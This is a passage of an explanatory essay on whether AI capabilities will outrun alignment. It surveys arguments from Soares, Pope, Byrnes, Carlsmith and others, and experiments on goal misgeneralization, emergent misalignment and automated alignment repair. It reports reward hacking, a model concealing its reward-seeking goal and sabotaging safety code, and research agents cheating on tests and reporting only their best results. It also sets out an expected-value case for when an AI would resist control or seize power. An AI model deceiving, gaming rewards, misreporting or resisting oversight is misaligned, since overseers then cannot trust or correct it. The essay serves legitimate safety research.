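The feedback and self-correction arguments also overlap, since both start from the idea that beliefs can be checked against something outside the mind and goals cannot. The first applies this idea during training and the second applies it afterwards. The attractor argument largely extends the idea over many training tasks, since each task rewards accurate thinking whatever else it rewards. If these three are one argument, only two separate arguments remain, and the combined figure drops to 0.6 × 75, or 45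 percent. Objections to the shared idea, such as the reply that an AI aiming at what people want would treat its moral mistakes as factual ones, weaken all three.

Humans are the main observed example of the skill that the shared assumption describes, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence by pointing to them. But their existence does not show whether training a neural network will produce the same skill. Soares is still inferring from evolution when he says that training will push systems into the well as natural selection pushed our ancestors.

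AI itself provides some evidence for the assumption. Bushnaq treats it as a known fact that a neural network that acts smart on its training data usually acts fairly smart elsewhere too, and he expects this to become truer as models improve. That supports a steady widening of skill, but it is weaker support for the leap into mastery of distant fields that Soares describes, because developers train today's models on material from nearly every field that people have written about. The claim about capabilities therefore still relies on the human case, although the reasons for expecting goals to go wrong do not need it.

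The argument about correction is separate from the others. It requires a capable planner, but the planner could have become capable through one general skill or many narrow ones. The argument would also still apply if goals turned out to be easy to describe. Its weak point is the assumption that capable systems will pursue outcomes single-mindedly, which the other arguments rely on less.

The DeepMind ratings fit this pattern. The raters broadly agreed with the claim about correction and with the claim that there is no reliable measure of whether an output is aligned. Items 21 and 22, which contain the conclusion that capabilities will generalize further than alignment, were among the most disputed. So people who accept that the available feedback is flawed can still disagree about whether it is flawed enough to cause that gap. The ratings are the opinions of eight people on one team, who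 also found that they often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much danger it implied.

Shah told Wiblin that he knows of "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he thinks that many arguments are suggestive enough to make the outcome plausible, and that this justifies a significant effort to prevent it.

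## Could alignment generalize further than capabilities instead?

All these reasons assume that a system's goals are harder to get right than its skills. Some researchers think the opposite. Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it, so an AI's grasp of what people want should generalize further than its ability to act.

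Millidge started from a remark in a paper about training language models on human feedback. This training often uses two networks, a reward model that scores answers and a policy that produces them. The researchers conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. He treats the reward model's job as roughly alignment and the policy's job as roughly capability, so the conjecture is the opposite of what Soares expects.

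### Judging and doing

Steven Byrnes sums up this position in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* with the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes making even though he has no idea how to make one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things nobody can do yet. An AI that became able to make the plague would already object to doing so, and in doubtful cases it could ask someone or hold back.

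Part of Millidge's evidence is that reward models are small. Developers often build one by adding a single layer to a trained large language model. The layer computes a score r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers describing the large model's internal state and w holds one weight for each number. If the list has 4,096 entries, the layer has about 4,096 weights, while the large model may have billions of parameters. So the large model must already represent much of what raters reward, in a form that a very simple formula can extract. This doesn't show that the formula stays accurate on answers unlike any the raters scored.

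Millidge also points out that in computer science, checking a proof generally takes much less work than finding one. Millidge further argues that a system that isn't sure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually come to no harm, whereas a system that has to act in an uncertain world must handle its uncertainty in just the right way. But caution helps only if the system notices that it is unsure, and a system that avoided everything unfamiliar would be little use for new work.

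His other arguments come from everyday life. He says people rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one, and their troubles come mostly from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it. He adds that young children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can bring it about. This is true, but toddlers' preferences often differ from the ones their parents hoped for. The example shows that a mind can easily extend its own preferences to new cases, but not that it will take on someone else's.

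The plague example is also easier than many real cases because it states the outcome. In October 2023 the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, put a harder case to Quintin Pope. A future AI offers a string of DNA and asks whether to put it into an organism. The person sees nothing wrong and says yes. The organism spreads through the population and seems harmless, but two days later everyone dies. This person opposes plagues as firmly as Byrnes does but can't recognise one. Similarly, the cook who shortens the manioc recipe would never choose to poison her family but does so without knowing it.

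Pope replied that he doesn't expect an AI to become so capable in a field where people can't give feedback. A system that writes moving poetry must have learned from examples labeled as moving or not, or from experiments that recorded which poems made readers cry. He thinks people will be able to interpret such labels at least partly, in bioengineering as well as poetry. But people can understand a label without learning anything about harm from it. For example, an AI could learn a lot about designing organisms from a record of which proteins bind to their targets, but that record would contain nothing about what happens if an organism escapes.

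Millidge's general claim that judging is easier than doing also fits badly with Pope's reason for expecting self-taught AI to stall. Pope thinks that in most fields an AI can't tell its good ideas from its bad ones well enough to learn from them. If judging were easier than doing in every field, AI systems could improve in all of them by filtering their own attempts, and their capabilities would spread faster too. In 2024 Millidge cited AI agents' struggles as a sign that acting is the hard part. OpenAI's agents have since become much better at acting, and research judgment is one of their main remaining weaknesses. So the optimists need the narrower claim that what people want is unusually easy for an AI to learn.

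### A pointer to what the model already knows

People write about their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict human writing has to learn about them. Millidge says values come "mostly for free" with this training. One of Byrnes's commenters cites examples of such writing, including millions of personal stories with readers' reactions, court judgments, philosophy books, and long debates about how an AI ought to behave. The commenter contrasts this material with the crude drives that Byrnes's fictional designer gave to humans.

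In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope explained how developers can make use of this knowledge. During pretraining, a model learns the probability of different texts. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task, often with rewards. In theory, Pope says, the result is the same as drawing texts from the pretrained model and keeping only those that earn a high reward:

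P(text | high reward) = P(text) × P(high reward | text) / P(high reward)

The first term on the right is what the model learned in pretraining, and the reward only changes how often each text comes up. If one in a thousand of the pretrained model's answers would earn a high reward, developers could generate about a thousand answers each time and keep the good one. Fine-tuning builds this filter into the model, so developers don't have to generate the extra answers. Pope adds that this works only if the model has learned the general pattern behind the data. A model that had merely memorised its training texts would have nothing suitable to select from.

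On this view, alignment only has to point at something the model already knows. Singling out one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, while teaching a model those concepts takes trillions of words. This is why fine-tuning a model into a helpful assistant can take far less training than pretraining it. The view also gives a reason to expect alignment to keep up with capabilities, because a more capable model will have a better concept of what people want, so the same pointer will pick out something more accurate.

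However, the model has also learned what raters approve of and how a helpful assistant in a story would talk. Each of these concepts takes about as many bits to specify as what people want, and all three lead to the same answer in most training cases. The short specification therefore helps developers only if their examples separate the right concept from similar ones, so unreliable ratings are still a problem.

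Pope describes a language model that developers trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. It steered every conversation towards a wedding party, and when it couldn't find a way to do that, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. Pope's point was that a system that does the same thing in every context is useless. The case also shows that training can go wrong even when the reward targets something the model knows well. The model knew how to write cheerfully, but hard training pushed it into one odd form of cheerful writing. Millidge concedes that a reward model can have weaknesses for a policy to find, especially when developers train the policy directly against it without limits and the policy is the more powerful network, as he says it typically is.

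People also disagree about how much of a modern model's behaviour still comes from pretraining. Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued in early 2025 that developers still mostly teach models to understand the world and follow instructions, with only a little reinforcement learning. Byrnes thought this was already less true of the new reasoning models, which developers had trained heavily to reach correct answers, and he expected later systems to differ again. As a system learns more from rewards for results, its developers can rely less on what it picked up from human writing.

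### Knowing and wanting

Few pessimists doubt that a capable AI will understand human wishes. Lucius Bushnaq says in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* that the main obstacle is not AIs being confused or mistaken about what their supervisors want them to want. Pessimists worry that an AI could understand those wishes without caring about them, as a con artist does with his victims' wishes. They describe this problem with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care".

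Millidge and Soares could therefore both be right. Millidge concludes that AI systems are increasingly likely to be able to understand our values, while Soares is worried about what they will aim at. Millidge recognises this gap between understanding values and pursuing them. He considers it trivial to make a planning system plan for a given set of values, but most agents also have trained habits that bypass planning, and he says he does not completely understand how to instil values in that part of an agent.

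The remark about reward models has the same gap. The reward model and the policy are separate networks, and only the policy acts. Its behaviour is aligned only as far as training has taught it to do what the reward model rewards. If the policy generalizes worse than the reward model, it may act badly in an unfamiliar situation even though the reward model would score the action correctly. A pessimist could therefore cite the same remark in support of the sharp left turn.

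Optimists can answer that the distinction between knowing and wanting fits a mind with one fixed goal, but not the systems developers actually build. Pope thinks people and AI models both change goals as their circumstances change. When he spoke on AXRP, for example, he was trying to explain himself well and not look stupid, rather than to choose the words that would most benefit the long-term future. If a model acts on a concept such as honesty in every context, it matters little whether we say it wants to be honest. But if goals depend on context, a model could explain very well why flattery is bad for people and still flatter the next user, because the two situations call up different habits.

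Even if training produces an AI that acts on the right concept, the AI may later develop ideas that the concept doesn't fit. Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI whose idea of lying depends on the equivalent of Newtonian mechanics, and which later comes to think in terms of something like quantum mechanics. Its old idea of a lie may no longer apply to the world in the same way. Pope has some evidence that such changes can be less disruptive than people fear. He told AXRP that researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI had taken a method for finding representations of truth inside one type of neural network and successfully applied it to an older type. But both networks had learned from human data, so they differed more in their architecture than in the ideas they had learned.

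Commenters on Byrnes's post suggested other reasons for hope. One argued that goals defined by concepts generalize better than goals defined by the senses. Genes have to define rewards in terms of things like sweetness, but an AI can learn goals defined by concepts such as human flourishing. The commenter still found it "wildly unlikely" that alignment would happen by default, and expected an AI's stated goals to get mixed up with its tendencies from training, as a teenager's ideals do with her impulses. Another commenter pointed out that people still avoid injury, even though the danger now comes from cars instead of lions, and predicted that nearly all AI training would strongly reinforce "don't kill humans".

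However, injury hurts in every new setting, so people keep learning to avoid it. An AI that faces a new way of harming people will learn to avoid it only if someone is still there to teach it.

### Close supervision or autonomous learning

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree largely because they picture different systems. The optimists picture an AI that works under close supervision, as most AIs do today, while the pessimists picture one that carries on open-ended learning on its own until its options and ways of thinking no longer resemble those it had in training. He goes through three reasons for optimism and has doubts about each.

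One assumption is that people will stay involved at nearly every step. Byrnes doubts that this will last, including in plans to have AI do alignment research. He doesn't object when researchers expect better tools to make them 50 percent more productive. But some expect AI to make them ten times as productive, or to replace them. He thinks this would take the kind of autonomous AI that alignment research is supposed to make safe, so the plan would depend on the result it was meant to produce.

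Another argument is that an AI could learn autonomously and remain obedient. It might find brilliant new approaches to protein design without rethinking its own motives. Byrnes asks what would limit its inventiveness to the assigned problem. He cites a 2023 discussion between Soares and Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Soares argued there that good autonomous thinking requires thinking about one's own thinking, which leads a mind to reinterpret its goals. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this. He considers the obedient autonomous AI neither safe by default nor doomed, and says he would need to know how developers trained it.

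Byrnes also doubts that obedience is enough. He thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak from research on dangerous viruses far outweighs any benefit. Scientists still do this research, often with government funding, even though they have the technical means to stop. Most of its funders presumably oppose a super-plague too but support the research anyway, so an AI that had learned their preferences perfectly might still help with it. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need some judgment of its own, which it couldn't have learned from the preferences that caused the problem. The argument that alignment generalizes further assumes that human preferences guide the AI, so it doesn't cover one that relies on its own judgment.

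The remaining reason for optimism is that developers can engineer an AI's motives directly, for example by making a learned concept its goal. Byrnes has little confidence that such a goal would survive as the AI keeps developing new ideas. In the comments, he observed that many optimists combine this reason with the previous one. They hope to engineer a desire to obey, then trust it to persist while the AI does the work people assign.

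If people assign AIs ordinary commercial work, Byrnes expects competition to favour AIs with less desire to obey, because these would make more money and control more resources. If people assign them alignment research, he thinks that obedience would not give an AI enough ethical judgment to recognise a good plan for building an AI with ethical judgment. A commenter replied that the AI could predict the consequences of each plan and people could judge them. Byrnes answered that an AI with superhuman understanding would still have to choose what to mention and which comparisons to draw, and that these choices depend on values, so nobody may be in control if the AI has the understanding and the person has the values.

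He offers one way out, which he calls a cop-out. People already hand the future to a generation whose choices they can't predict, and they mostly feel good about it. Developers could try to give AIs social and moral drives they approve of, probably humanlike ones, and accept whatever those AIs came to want after learning and reflection. He doesn't think current training does this by default.

This reconciliation explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Pope's position doesn't depend on people approving every step, because he denies that capabilities will run far ahead of the data. In the debate with Shapira, he said he expected alignment methods to keep improving alongside capabilities, as car suspension has improved alongside engines. A suspension from the 1960s would perform badly in a modern racing car, but engineers know how to build a better one. He expected the methods to work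 imperfectly on superintelligent systems, but well enough to prevent human extinction.

### How exact do an AI's motives have to be?

Carlsmith accepts that training may give AI strange motives, but asks why this should be fatal. He is challenging a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that training produces a tangle of alien drives, and that a powerful AI acting on them creates a future that is worthless to people. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic, and said he was speaking only for himself.

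He accepts that an AI that pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with all its power would produce a terrible world. But he thinks developers should build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, rather than one that people could trust to run the universe, and he expects this to tolerate more error. Similarly, finding the most catlike image possible requires an almost perfect concept of a cat, because the search will exploit any flaw in the concept, but a less exact concept is enough to recognise cats in ordinary photographs. Image classifiers do this well enough to be useful, even on unfamiliar photographs, although tiny alterations that no person would notice can fool them.

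Similarly, he imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If honesty would have kept the AI from lying its way to power, schmonesty may do so too, as long as the two still agree where it matters. People's ideas of honesty also differ a little, but we don't conclude that everyone whose idea differs from ours will deceive us in a crisis.

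The book argues that an AI with many complicated drives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, which will make more power attractive. Carlsmith replies that the AI might still decide against taking power, because it is also averse to certain actions and to the consequences of failure. In an invented example, an AI expects 90 points if it accepts human control and 1,000 if it takes over the world. If it is sure to succeed, only an aversion worth more than 910 points will hold it back. If its developers have limited its options so that it has a one in ten chance of success, and failure is worth 0 points, then trying is worth 100 points and an aversion of just over 10 is enough. Carlsmith therefore has most hope for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict. He hopes that these AIs will do much of the work of making later ones safe.

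He doesn't think developers should make the aversion infinite, because an AI with an absolute prohibition would be too afraid of breaking it to be useful. He prefers motives that apply to the action itself. An AI with such motives would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later, and it would obey an instruction to shut down even though it could then obey no more instructions.

The comparison with photographs is the weak point, because nobody arranges ordinary photographs to fool a classifier. An AI that looks for loopholes in its rules may find cases where schmonesty differs from honesty. Carlsmith recognises this problem and partly answers it by suggesting that an AI might pursue a long-term result only because its instructions tell it to. If its idea of following instructions began to fail in a strange situation, its pursuit of the result might weaken too, making the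 AI less useful rather than more dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of his objection in the book's supplement. They say that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test and train it at its new level before giving it such an opportunity. Yudkowsky has also said that the book doesn't rely much on the idea that slightly wrong values are disastrous, because he doesn't expect current methods to get that close to the intended values. He expects an AI to roughly pick up some of them, and to find that what best satisfies them outside training is very different from what people hoped.

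Carlsmith is less pessimistic than they are, but he shares their alarm at the prospect of relying on strange motives to stop an AI smarter than people from taking power. He wants developers to move to some other method before building a superintelligence.

### What each side would have to show

Suppose training has produced a skilled and well-behaved AI, which then keeps learning until it has options its developers never considered. The two sides disagree about whether it will still behave acceptably, and this disagreement doesn't require a view about human evolution.

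The optimists have a good case that the AI will know what people want. They would also have to show that training can select the concept of what people want over others that fit the same examples, and that this concept will govern the AI's actions as well as its words. They would then need either evidence that the motive survives when the AI's own ideas change, or a way for people to keep checking that doesn't make the AI uncompetitive.

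The pessimists would have to show that imperfect motives in an AI would lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong long-term values lead to a worthless future, but none that slightly wrong standards of obedience lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Such an argument would also have to explain why present training generalizes as well as it does. The pessimists can point to failures such as the early negative result in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where the benefit of the training faded on tests further from the training material, but that result doesn't imply catastrophe. They also need Byrnes's premise that AI will learn autonomously, which Pope largely rejects.

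The two sides even disagree about whether anyone can investigate this now. Byrnes thinks observing today's models can't settle what happens after a transition they haven't been through. Carlsmith thinks experiments can address much of the question, because researchers can train an AI to choose well among one set of options and then see what it does with a very different set.

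## What have experiments on AI models shown?

Pope argued in 2023 that researchers could already test whether gains in capability break alignment. He listed eight alignment techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, such as a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. Researchers would pick one of each at random, apply both to a model, and test whether the advance made the alignment technique less effective.

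Pope predicted that no pair would interfere catastrophically, though he expected smaller problems. If developers redesigned a model to look things up in a database, for instance, they might have to readjust its human-feedback training, but he thought ordinary engineering would be enough. He made an exception for techniques that examine a network's internal structure, because a new design may work differently inside. He was also more worried about AI systems that refine their own training data, since a model gets its values mostly from data.

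Several of Pope's advances only make training more efficient, for example by storing numbers less precisely, and a developer could adopt them without making a model more capable. The sharp left turn concerns a change in what a model can do. A fair test would therefore start with a model whose alignment training worked, train it further until it had clearly new abilities, and then put it in situations that neither the alignment training nor the later training covered. Researchers would need to compare it with a copy that had only the capability training, to see whether the alignment training still made a difference. They would also have to check that the model was still competent, since a confused model can give harmful answers without having a bad aim. Most experiments so far meet only some of these conditions.

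### Games in which the goal went wrong

The simplest examples of skills that generalize without the intended goal come from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI to play CoinRun, in which a character starts on the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the AI still dodged and jumped well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

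The designers wanted the AI to get the coin and rewarded it only for that, so the training signal was correct throughout. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in every training level, so scores could not be used to tell the two goals apart, as with the drain-finder and the collapse-finder.

Other games gave similar results. An AI that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. In a third game, the AI earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the AI went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and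 colleagues compare this with people's love of food, but their results do not depend on the comparison.

The CoinRun researchers also found that one AI could contain two different wrong goals. One part of the AI estimated how well the game was going, and another chose the moves. The first part gave its highest estimates when the character stood next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the second part moved the character straight through it and onwards in all 114 cases. This fits Ramana Kumar's doubt that a trained system has a single adjustable goal.

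The problem was easy to fix. When 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the AI went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the AI to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a different kind of agent generalized correctly after it kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. But the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had set it up that way. Developers of a general AI system would have to guess which features of its training happen to go together.

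The experiments show that gradient descent can produce a capable system with the wrong goal, which supports one part of the sharp left turn argument without relying on the analogy to human evolution. The programs did not become more capable between training and testing, so the experiments don't show whether greater capability makes the problem worse.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models offer a stranger case, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved models on code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, and also began to behave badly when asked general questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some answers suggested violence as a way to make quick money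 or called for the end of humanity. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the data presented as educational, did not change in this way.

The educational version shows that the code itself was not the cause. Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, told the podcast host Qureshi (2026) his leading theory, which is that the new training changes the character the chatbot plays, as in the persona selection model. Human writing contains few people who sabotage Python code but are otherwise kind, so a generally malicious character fits the new examples better. Evans says this is not a full explanation, but when OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning about adopting a "bad boy persona".

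Both sides of the debate can use this result. A little training on one topic undid good behaviour on a huge range of others, which suggests that the alignment was shallow. But Soares argues that a system's objective is a free parameter, which would mean that the new objective could be almost anything. These models instead turned into recognisable human villains, which favours the optimists' view that training selects among characters the model already knows. Evans expects narrow training in good behaviour to spread in the same way, but he adds that developers want one particular kind of good behaviour, very reliably, and almost any departure from it is bad. If a billion people use a chatbot and each has a one in a thousand chance of meeting seriously misaligned behaviour, about a million will meet it.

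The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original study's best-known figure, a misalignment rate of about 20 percent, came from eight questions that its researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein compared copies of each model trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. They had each copy complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of twelve open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, did so in both training runs.

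Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. If this pattern continued, alignment would be less likely to keep pace with capabilities. But the correlation is based on thirteen models, and Evans says that researchers do not understand well how the effect relates to model strength. He thinks that stronger models are not immune and can do more damage when they go wrong.

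Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models learned the task before they became misaligned. One run had learned 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment compared with the secure copy. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, developers could have stopped training before that happened and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. In the other two, they could have kept 75 and 87 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

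Other results make this conclusion less reassuring. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run with better broad alignment at the same or lower training loss. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a developer who stops early accepts a somewhat higher loss, but competition may make that loss hard to accept. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their two most susceptible models behaved much like its fully trained version, even though they had stopped its training early.

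Evans found that several common fixes hid the problem. His team trained a model on recipes that were ordinary except for the seafood ones, which contained something harmful. The many normal recipes seemed to dilute the bad ones. Asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo. The model would have passed a safety test that never mentioned the sea. Models given further training on good behaviour also looked aligned in ordinary tests, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the context of the bad training.

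Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, each trained on thirteen datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, and left out questions related to the topic of the training. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour. But models with nearly identical overall misalignment rates misbehaved in different ways, so a single score could stay the same even if, say, deception replaced toxic language.

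None of this training made a model generally more capable. Emergent misalignment shows that alignment can be easy to overturn and hard to inspect, which would matter a great deal during a sharp left turn, but it does not show that becoming more capable overturns alignment.

### When cheating earns the reward

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closer, because the bad behaviour began in training for a useful skill. As Evans describes it to Qureshi, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the cheating generalized to other kinds of bad behaviour. When asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not like this. It then answered that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant. It also tried to sabotage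 a real safety research project when the researchers had it work on the project's code.

This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's point about flawed feedback than for his point about goals that fit the training cases and fail elsewhere. In CoinRun the reward was right, but the AI learned the wrong goal from it. Here the reward was wrong because cheating scored well. The model learned to cheat, and this affected its behavior surprisingly widely.

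Developers may be able to limit the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour through inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that gives the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Tan and colleagues used it to cut emergent misalignment in one model from about 20 percent to about 3 percent, but that targeted prompts could bring much of the bad behaviour back. The technique also requires developers to know or suspect that the training rewards something bad.

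MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that preventing the model from cheating was an effective remedy. So the result supports the claim that capability training can damage alignment when its rewards are exploitable. How much this matters for the sharp left turn depends on whether developers can find the exploits as quickly as increasingly capable models do.

### Good examples before capability training

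OpenAI ran something closer to Pope's test in its March 2026 study of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a model into a product. It made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which AI systems faced a dilemma and behaved well. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, much of it reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI gave them no safety training, to isolate the effect of the documents. The three versions ended up about equally capable.

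| Tests after the capability training | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the dilemmas in the documents | Good documents best, no documents next, bad documents worst |
| Realistic chat, including conversations that tend to produce deception | Good and bad documents about equal, and both at least as good as none |
| Work as an agent, including impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference on average |

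The documents had the expected effect only on tests that resembled them. On one chat test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suggest that both sets of documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, making good behaviour easier to learn later.

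As Soares would expect, the later reinforcement learning mattered more than the character that developers had tried to instil beforehand. But scores on every chat test except one about blackmail improved during that training, which rewarded only correct answers and included no lessons in good behaviour. If training for skill tended to pull a model's aims away from what people want, these scores should have fallen.

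Results from one model are weak evidence for either side. The researchers used a single kind of document and think that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They also say such documents might teach a model to recognise alignment tests instead of making it better aligned. Pope's test requires a technique that works to begin with. This one worked in the smaller models of *Alignment Pretraining*, but OpenAI's results do not show that it ever improved its model's behaviour as an agent, so the capability training may have had no such improvement to undo.

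### Longer tasks and larger systems

The argument that a capable AI will resist correction assumes that it pursues some goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent the errors of current models are. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

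Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of open models on science questions, software engineering and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When a model attempted the same question repeatedly, the attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked a question about its own disconnection. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in several settings, less consistent errors on hard ones, though the trend on hard questions was noisy.

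Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, few real systems would fit the expected-value calculation about shutdown, in which an AI starts to resist once its chance of success passes 90 percent. An erratic AI can still do great harm, but it is less likely to carry out a long plan against its operators.

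Their method can detect a consistent wrong goal only when that goal leads to wrong answers on the test, so a model that had a different goal but answered correctly would show no bias. They also found that combining several attempts made errors more coherent, so a system built from many copies of a model might be more consistent than any one of them. Companies are also trying hard to make agents more reliable over long tasks, which would reduce the variance without correcting whatever bias remains.

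Anthropic reported in 2026 that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This matches the pattern the sharp left turn argument predicts, in which capability rises and alignment falls. But it may be a different problem, because agents can work in teams without any change to their own goals. Human organisations also sometimes do things that few of their members would do alone.

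### Failures that researchers repaired

The strongest recent evidence for the optimists comes from work on repairing alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again.

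For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 percent of its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, and uneven results lower that mean. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would have an arithmetic mean of 50 percent but a geometric mean of only 30 percent. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, so an agent could not succeed by making a model useless.

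Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, models trained with these methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. They did better in almost every comparison when an automated auditor held long conversations with the models to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The CoinRun result was similar, in that varied training taught the AI to go for the coin.

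The methods also worked on stronger models, up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on. This bears on Krakovna and colleagues' version of the argument, which predicts that alignment techniques will stop working as systems become more capable. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model on a broad capability index, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap using just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Earlier in the year, *A3*, by the Anthropic-supported researchers Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), described an automated agent that made similar repairs, reducing flattery, political bias and vulnerability to one kind of trick for getting past a model's refusals.

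These repairs make the pessimists' forecast that techniques will fail rapidly look less likely for modest steps in capability. A 4.7-fold increase in size is a modest step, and most of the models in the main experiments had only a few billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also applied each method separately to the larger model, instead of aligning one model and then making it more capable, as Pope's test requires. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

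The researchers deliberately chose failures that a benchmark can measure, so the results are weak evidence about failures that people can't easily recognise. Evans gives a small example of a failure that a standard benchmark would probably miss and that a user who asked only once couldn't notice. He found that Claude put a lower probability on a collapse of the AI investment bubble when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

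### Agents that broke their rules

The agents doing these repairs sometimes tried to cheat. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could obtain test answers it was not supposed to have and report only its best results. The company therefore had another copy of Claude check about 1,600 records of the research agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent.

These cases of agents exceeding their authority resemble a small-scale sharp left turn, because a skilled system ignores a limit its developers set, but they could have three different causes. The agent may have learned to respect limits only in familiar situations, so its alignment failed to generalize. The task may have rewarded the wrong thing, since these agents were working for a higher score. Or the agent may have lost track of its instructions during a long job, an erratic error of the kind Hägele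 and colleagues describe.

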